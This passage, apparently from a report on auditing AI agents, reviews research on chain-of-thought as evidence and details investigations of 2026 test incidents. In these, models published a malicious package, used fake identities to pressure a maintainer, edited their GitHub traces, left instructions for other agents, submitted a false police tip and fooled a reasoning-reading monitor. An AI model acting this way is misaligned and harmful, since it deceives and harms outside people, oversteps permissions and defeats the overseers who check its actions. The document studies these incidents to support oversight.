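The best evidence for keeping reasoning comes from tasks that a model can't do well without it. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave an agent a small file system and told it to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The agent was sometimes told that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work out the current state from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning.

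The researchers then swapped the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one file had started out locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its original reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 of them when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. Filler text of the same length didn't improve the agent's behaviour, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the extra computation.

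The written reasoning is far more useful to an auditor than a plausible story, because it was part of how the agent reached its action. But a single sentence in it may not be the reason for that action. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the agent's move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the overall plan in the text rather than the individual fact an auditor might quote as its reason. Swapping the reasoning also affected models differently in a harder version, where the lock had changed before the decision. It still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

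The effect is smaller when the task is easier to do without reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested an agent on 400 choices between two actions in a simulated household. Removing its written rationale lowered its accuracy from 86.5% to 80.75%, so it probably didn't need the text for most of its correct choices. Choosing a cooling rate of 5 after a rate of 10 has failed seems more like these choices than like tracking a series of hidden locks. The agent setting the cooling rate could easily have chosen 5 without writing anything, in which case its written reasoning would be weaker evidence of why it did.

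According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a 2025 study by Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

Even informative reasoning is useful only if the reader can judge whether it is correct. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges a model's analysis of possible security flaws in code, along with the code and the correct answer. The judges had to label each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one model, they were right 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 53%. Across three models, they recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Checking technical reasoning may therefore require an expert, which limits how many tool calls a company can check this way.

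Most of these experiments used small open models, and the evidence on the newest commercial ones is less encouraging. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models but still described its reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The main reason to trust written reasoning is that the model needs it to complete the task, and this reason no longer applies when the model can complete the task without it.

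Stored reasoning can still help investigators spot trouble. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI expects its chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A written plan to break a rule is a strong lead, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the agent had no such aim.

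### The dispute over logging the reasoning

Audit system designers disagree about whether to store reasoning. The Agent Flight Recorder leaves it out. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

The objection about stability applies mainly to comparisons across many runs. An investigator examining one cracked bracket needs the text from one run, and a hash protects free-form text as well as it protects a table. Privacy is a serious concern, but the recorder can already encrypt each event with its own key, so it could do the same for reasoning. The contractual restriction is the hardest objection to answer because better engineering can't remove it.

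Another argument for leaving reasoning out is that a convincing explanation may stop an auditor from looking further. Someone who reads that the agent chose 5 "for a safe margin" may never think to test the remark in the tool's description.

The Agent Execution Record, Oracle's design, takes the opposite approach and has the agent state its reasons at each step. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may make up a tidy story, fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases, or write more without adding insight, and that different models explain themselves in different styles. Besides drawing the comparison with doctors' case notes, they argue that self-reports are more useful than no structured reasons at all, and that nobody can study how reliable self-reports are without collecting them. With enough records, for example, a company could check whether experts disagree more often with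 the agent's verdicts when it reported low confidence.

The comparison with medical notes works better for observations than for motives. If a doctor writes that a patient has a fever, or an agent writes that a listener is down, someone else can check it against a thermometer reading or a tool result. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, an instruction to explain how each source shaped the answer didn't reliably improve disclosure. That instruction is close to the one agents follow when they fill in the Agent Execution Record, so the record may not reliably disclose motives either.

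Asking for reasons can also change what the agent does. When Sun and colleagues told models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model would say it intended to call a tool and then fail to produce a valid call. An operator who adds reason fields should test the agent with and without them.

On balance, it is better to keep the model's reasoning wherever the contract allows it, because it can suggest which features of the context to change in a rerun and reveal plans that the tool calls alone would not. Neither the original chain of thought nor any reasons the agent wrote for the log should go into a field labelled "cause", and the record should keep the two separate because the agent may have written the reasons in the log for a different purpose.

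### What a customer can store

The choice isn't always the operator's to make. Li and colleagues describe four levels of access to a model's reasoning, which would look like this for the bracket:

| Level | What the host could store |
|---|---|
| Internal computation | The model's activations as it wrote the call at 5 °C per minute |
| Raw reasoning | Every word the model wrote before the call, including rates it considered and dropped |
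| Processed reasoning | A summary or filtered version from the provider |
| Explanation for the user | "I chose 5 °C per minute to stay within the stress limit." |

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can store the raw reasoning and, with more effort, the activations. A customer of a closed model can store only what the provider sends back, which may be a summary. A summary may omit hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose the model wrote that 7 would probably work too, but that 5 was the "typical" value. A summary might reduce this to "selected a conservative rate", leaving out the remark that the auditor most needs to test.

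Davies and Bearman explain that developers may withhold a model's raw reasoning because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. They propose that developers give qualified outside parties access to it. That would help researchers check a developer's claims about a model, but it wouldn't automatically give the bracket's manufacturer the reasoning behind one cooling rate.

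Before relying on stored reasoning, an operator needs to settle with its provider whether the interface returns the original text or a processed version, whether the contract allows the operator to keep it, and how long the provider keeps any text it doesn't return. If the provider returns only a summary and deletes the original after a month, an investigator two years later will have only the summary, even if the host kept everything it received.

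Hosts can also lose reasoning that they did receive. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard chat templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. A host that saves only the final context would then keep the tool calls but lose the reasoning before most of them. To keep that reasoning, the host has to save each output as it arrives. It also has to save the exact context the model received, because an auditor who restored the deleted reasoning before a rerun would be testing a decision made from a different context.

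## Anthropic's investigation of four incidents from its transcripts

A customer who investigates an agent may lack the raw reasoning, the exact context or the model itself. Anthropic had all three in the summer of 2026, when it investigated how its own models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had full transcripts, could rerun the models from any point and could examine their internal activations. Anthropic took two days to find the first three incidents, and it revised its first explanation of the models' behavior less than six weeks after giving it.

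### Four exercises that reached real systems

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must find a hidden piece of information, the flag, by breaking into a made-up target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because the test environment, which came from an outside company called Irregular, was set up incorrectly. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products.

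Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, covers seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. They make up four incidents:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's live database.
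- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, and did so in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted a user's account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched elsewhere, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
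- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. It went on to enter an outside machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

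### Finding the actions

The transcripts had been in storage for months before anyone noticed the incidents in them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected the activity.

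The review also missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The Opus 4.6 run was among them, although its record was available all along. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

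Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from security tests, other tests and training. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small check on the method, since the searchers already knew what those incidents looked like. The first scan would have excluded any run that reached a real system without leaving a recognisable sign in its transcript. The result also doesn't rule out milder incidents.

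Anthropic even had to correct two claims about the actions' effects outside the model. The September report originally stated that the malicious package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had entered several neighbouring systems. The next day, Anthropic changed these to less than an hour and one system.

In the PyPI case, some outside evidence was public. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a newsletter by a journalist who covered the incident, describes how an outsider correctly identified the package, which Anthropic's July report hadn't named. The identification confirmed that the package had existed, but it couldn't show what the model had done with the leaked credentials.

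### The first explanation

In its July report, Anthropic based its explanation of the attacks mainly on what the models had written. The models had written that the systems they found were part of the exercise and, in the Mythos 5 run, that the internet itself was a simulation. Anthropic concluded that they had believed this falsely but "arguably reasonably", because it had told them there was no internet access. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend.

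That report acknowledged that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that a system was real. It also quoted Mythos 5's reasoning, early in the run, that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Mythos 5 then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged.

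By 31 August, Anthropic had become less confident in this explanation. It suspected "motivated reasoning", in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It hadn't yet determined whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

The September report withdrew the July claim. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when the only basis was Claude's own statements. It now attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Apart from the newly found Opus 4.6 run, Anthropic used the same transcripts as in July. It reached the new explanation by reading them more closely and running experiments on the models.

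### The same evidence without the story around it

Anthropic still relied mainly on reading the written reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning treated 72% of the tool results as part of a simulation and took no position on another 27%. It clearly identified a result as a sign of the real internet in only three places, about 1%. In one of them, the reasoning noted that a website's bot protection seemed real, but by the next action it had returned to the conclusion that the environment was a simulation.

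To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all, Anthropic showed each result to a fresh instance of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged that 79% of the results came from real systems.

The research model showed a smaller gap. It had spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before deciding it was a complete replica. During that period, it classed 31% of the evidence as real in its reasoning, while a fresh instance classed 66% as real. The two models' rates aren't directly comparable, because the research model was debating the question and Mythos 5 mostly wasn't.

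These tests show that the models could read the evidence correctly, but not that the original readings were dishonest. The fresh instances had to answer a direct question, which nobody had asked during the runs, and they hadn't seen the statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement should need more evidence before accepting that a website is real. But the evidence accumulated over hundreds of actions, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested its assumption after reaching the internet.

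Belief in a simulation couldn't explain the other two models' attacks. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users. The Opus 4.6 version never described its surroundings as simulated, though 87% of its reasoning passages treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Only 1% mentioned that a system might belong to an unrelated third party.

### Questions put to a paused model

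Anthropic could also interview the models at any point in a run. It cut the transcript there, added a human message with a question, and generated the model's answer. The question was not part of the original run, so each answer is a new statement from the model and not part of the run's record.

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to about 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. If an investigator had asked only at publication, the model would have seemed sincerely convinced that nothing was real.

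The rate jumped again, to about 40%, after the software compacted the model's context a second time, replacing a long history with a shorter version. The shorter version may have left out some of the earlier reasoning that had kept the rate low. An auditor repeating such a test would therefore need both the compacted text and the original history.

The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't see, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and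 lowered it to 1% or 2%.

Opus 4.7 gave a different explanation. It answered yes 89% of the time when Anthropic asked whether the company was real, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the system. But when Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission.

The research model admitted fault most readily. When told in a question that it had treated evidence for a simulation more generously than evidence against one, it at least partly agreed in every answer. In 28% of the answers, it also concluded that the environment was real after all.

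It's hard to know how much these concessions reveal about the original decisions. Opus 4.7 may have realised its mistake only when the question drew attention to it, or it may have given the answer the questioner seemed to expect. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a pointed one about the internet. The contradictions are stronger evidence than any single answer, because if a model gives two incompatible accounts of its beliefs, at least one of them is wrong.

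### Reruns with edited evidence

Anthropic used resampling to test the action as well as the explanation. It edited the transcripts at chosen points, let the models continue, and had another model judge whether they still took the action under investigation. In the longer reruns, a Claude model made up the tool results because the original systems were no longer available.

For Opus 4.7, the rerun began after it had found the real company. Anthropic added either evidence that the company was real or evidence that the model had no permission to attack it:

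| Change to the transcript | Only read data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass its login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice from the system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

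The percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version and, if so, the drop from 69% to 23% is unlikely to be chance. Information about permission made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none. An auditor needs this kind of evidence to identify the basis of a decision.

Mythos 5's behavior was harder to explain. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, after editing the preceding tool result to make the internet look more real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, whether the evidence suggested a real internet, a simulated one or neither. In reruns from an earlier point, when the model was still exploring, the rate was between about 74% and 89% in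 all three conditions, with no clear effect from the evidence.

If the model had acted because it was confident that nothing was real, weakening that confidence should have made it act less. The result therefore counts against the July explanation. But believing in a simulation still mattered. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was a live host on the public internet, the model never went on to publish the package by the original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Even slight doubt that the internet was real seems to have been enough for the model to carry on, and only an explicit statement seems to have removed that doubt.

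The model's own recent actions also affected whether it stopped. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model to interact only with systems named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the message came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without the message. Anthropic found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model transcripts. An auditor who saw such an instruction in a log would also have to consider how much the model had done since receiving it.

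### A good outcome that was mostly luck

The most encouraging evidence in the July report was that the research model, the newest of the three models covered, stopped on its own after recognising a real company. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better to evidence that a company is real.

The reruns made that reading much less convincing. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had originally stopped and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one or made other details look fake, the rate fell to zero, so evidence that the company was real did contribute to the decision, but it usually wasn't enough to make the model back off.

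The transcript was an accurate record of what happened, but it captured one outcome of a decision that could easily have gone the other way. A single log can't reveal those odds. Nor can the 5.5% by itself predict how long the attack would have lasted. If every set of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be:

1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 0.43

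But if the decisions were closely linked, a model that continued once might continue almost indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know how closely linked they were.

Another set of edits inserted text into the model's reasoning. The model always backed off after an inserted statement that the situation was real, and never after one that it was simulated. A neutral insertion raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so interrupting the reasoning may have had some effect of its own. Such experiments therefore need a neutral version for comparison.

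Anthropic also tested whether the impossible task had contributed to the attack. It changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. With this change, the research model gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was gone. So the lack of a way out was part of the reason for the attack, though it was never among the model's stated reasons for any particular attack.

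These experiments have their own weaknesses. The edited results and invented responses may not have matched what the original systems would have returned. The models also continued from transcripts that already contained harmful actions, which may have encouraged more of them. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the outcomes and couldn't check them all by hand. It has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect all the conditions similarly.

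### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic used two tools to compare the models' statements with their internal states. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that normally come before a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that something was real, although the surrounding reasoning contained no such language. The template lens showed signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts that it didn't write down.

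They don't establish that it had such doubts. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the 19% is hard to interpret without a rate for actions that didn't mention a simulation. The autoencoder's descriptions can also include made-up details. It sometimes described Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions as "building a justification for continuing", and its output showed stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers. But the model was visibly writing a justification in those answers, so the autoencoder may have been describing the text rather than detecting a hidden motive.

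The research model's answers provide a slightly better comparison. The model was asked whether it would continue if its target were confirmed to be real. It answered no in 225 of 300 responses, but continued the task anyway in 210 of those. The autoencoder gave stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable signs in responses where the model treated the target as real and stopped. The difference is in the expected direction but is based on very few cases.

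Anthropic regards the internal evidence as inconclusive on its own. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The September report's claims about which evidence changed the models' actions are therefore better supported than its claims about what the models believed.

### Causes that no transcript contains

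Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, then sampled one turn. Mythos 5 declined to continue about 23% of the time. Most of the others declined more than half the time, and two newer or smaller models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, always did. Every model had the same context, so the decision to continue depended partly on the model. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the other models were continuing actions they hadn't chosen.

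Anthropic then looked for a cause in training but found no single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated. It was right in those episodes, which may have made it more likely to assume that other environments were simulated too.

Anthropic had stronger evidence about some exercises it had removed from the training. They were designed to teach the model when to accept failure, and Anthropic removed them partly because it feared they were making the model lazy. In a comparison that only the developer could have run, it later tested the finished Mythos 5 against a version that started from the same midpoint in training but received more of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the average score was about 2.8 for that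 version and 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake.

Anthropic also rebuilt the exercise as a simulation to see how often the behaviour would recur. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. This was correct in the simulation, so the runs couldn't show how the same model would behave if it mistook a real situation for a fake one.

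### A monitor that believed the reasoning

The model's written reasoning misled an automated monitor as well as Anthropic's first investigators. Anthropic tested a monitor that uses Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and would probably have missed the incident. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as therefore allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

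Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The monitor caught the research model's incident only when it could read the reasoning, where the model had written about the harm it was causing, and raised no alarm when given just the tool calls and results. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any transcript that either version flags. This would cost more and probably produce more false alarms, but either version alone would have missed one of these two incidents.

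Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a classifier that evaluates individual actions, and it also performed poorly on the research model. It would have blocked only 7% of that model's actions, compared with 66% of Mythos 5's and 55% of Opus 4.7's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed.

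### Who has checked the findings

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company examining its own models. Anthropic chose the transcripts, questions, edits and graders, and it has an interest in how people understand the incidents. The September report is more credible because Anthropic replaced a favourable explanation with a less favourable one and acknowledged a training mistake. Even so, the main experiments cover three incidents, and Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the Opus 4.6 case.

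Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of the reasoning and tool calls. To repeat the reruns or internal measurements, they would also need access to the model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

METR is best placed to provide an independent check. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic was giving METR researchers the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews.

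METR doesn't appear to have published the results of its incident investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate METR document that assesses Anthropic's August risk report. The review is based only on that report, not on the incident transcripts, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's explanation of the attacks. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

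## Other incident investigations: a government test, real websites and a deleted database

Anthropic found its four incidents by searching transcripts it already had. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the first sign of trouble came from the network.

### An alarm on the network

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI left the internet connection open so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Both were normal practice in its cyber tests.

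On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

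The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, so the agents had been acting against real people for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. The general network monitoring caught the activity because this agent had used Tor to get around a restriction. Ordinary web traffic to GitHub might not have set off an alarm, since the agents were allowed to use the internet.

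The alert revealed only that data was leaving by an unusual route. To find out what the agents had done, AISI reviewed the transcripts of all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve its code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

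### Evidence that the agent could edit

When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. An investigator who relied on the visible page would therefore have read the edited version. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agent had left behind, so outsiders can now examine it only through whatever copies AISI and GitHub kept.

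One agent also left public messages on GitHub telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and followed these instructions, so part of the reason for their actions was in another run's transcript. An auditor who read only a later agent's transcript could see it use an existing account, but would have to search the other runs to learn which agent had created it.

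In August, AISI couldn't say when the agent had realised its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope, which may have pushed it to try other routes. But that doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive people, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed that instruction.

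### Sixteen statements that the target was real

AISI returned to the question of belief in October with a replay of the most serious run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used the same basic idea as Anthropic's resampling, but they edited the compacted summary of the run instead of individual tool results. The replay worked like this:

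1. Cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, and have the software summarise everything up to that point.
2. Add between 0 and 16 statements to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with an AI simulator inventing the tool results so that nothing reached the real internet.
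4. Separately, give the model the same summary and ask it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

The added statements changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs, though Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparing an attack as continuing it. A sample of 25 can't rule out a small effect, because a true rate of 89% would still produce 25 out of 25 about one time in twenty. But a model that was attacking only because it thought the maintainer was fictional should have stopped in far more than 11% of runs.

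The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The model continued in 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition therefore stopped the model in most runs, which 16 statements of fact had not done, although it's disturbing that it failed at all. In one of the three runs, the model's reasoning included a discussion of contradictions in the summary, which still described an attack in progress alongside the order not to attack. A prohibition in the original instructions might have worked better.

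These results differ somewhat from Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI incident, where one explicit statement that the system was real kept Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route. The incidents, the wording and the point in the run where the edit was made all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the discrepancy. An auditor shouldn't assume that a fact that changes a model's behaviour at one point in one run will do so elsewhere.

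The software's original summary wrongly described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these words with neutral terms in all their experiments, including those with no added statements, so their replay can't show how much the original wording contributed to the attack. An operator who kept only such summaries would have a record that presents real people as characters in an exercise.

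### Answers and reasons that didn't match the actions

Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack under conditions where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

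Reading the reasoning would often not have revealed the problem. In the runs where a model attacked, it explicitly considered harm to real people or systems 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. An auditor would have found no sign in the other transcripts that the model had weighed the risk.

Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, with a frequency of 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also have. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of completing the task.

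A tool-call log could have shown that one of these arguments was unsound. The model cited the match between the project's subject and the exercise's theme as a sign that the designers had planted the project. But the model had found the project by searching GitHub for that theme, so a match was inevitable. The log would include that search even if the model never mentioned it again, but it can't establish why the model attacked.

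AISI also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to one run. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a correct statement that the tool results were made up.

Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise tests more often. AISI's data don't settle the question. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, while the newer models considered this much more often. If a company replays an incident with its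 latest model and the model behaves well, it may have done so only because it recognised the replay.

AISI and Anthropic both examined the transcripts in this investigation, whereas Anthropic's review of its own incidents at first lacked the advantage of a second organisation. They published their assessments alongside each other on 23 October, and both counted nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. A few researchers at each organisation had access to the unredacted transcripts. The two groups shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement isn't fully independent. AISI has also given METR access for an outside review.

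### A false tip to the police

Two weeks before the AISI reports, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the known impact as minimal and considered the behaviour significantly less severe than its four cybersecurity incidents.

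The link-shortening cases show how a complete log can still be hard to read. If the tool's log holds only the short address the agent requested, it doesn't show where the link led. The recorder would also have to save the final address, since the short link may no longer work by the time anyone investigates.

Outsiders can check very little of the report, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The best-known case is the exception, because the organisation involved spoke publicly. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October,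 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The website therefore had a record of the action from the start, and its spam filter had worked. But the record did not help anyone find the incident, because nobody had a reason to look up one discarded message or to suspect that an AI model had written it. Anthropic knew whose model it was and the police had the tip, but nobody could connect the two until Anthropic contacted the police.

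Most of the delay in notifying the police seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, the company then took less than three weeks to notify the police. Faster notification would have helped, but the larger failure was that nobody noticed the tip when the model sent it.

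The website's record doesn't show why the model pressed the button. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence may not explain the police tip. The model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Submitting a tip is an obvious example task for a page with a tip form, so the model may have been following its instructions without recognizing that a real detective might read the result. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the exact instructions and some reruns, for example with an added line saying that the forms were live.

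In another case in the report, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A log of the calls would show that the model submitted them, but an auditor would also need the instructions to know that it should have stopped.

### A database that the agent said was gone

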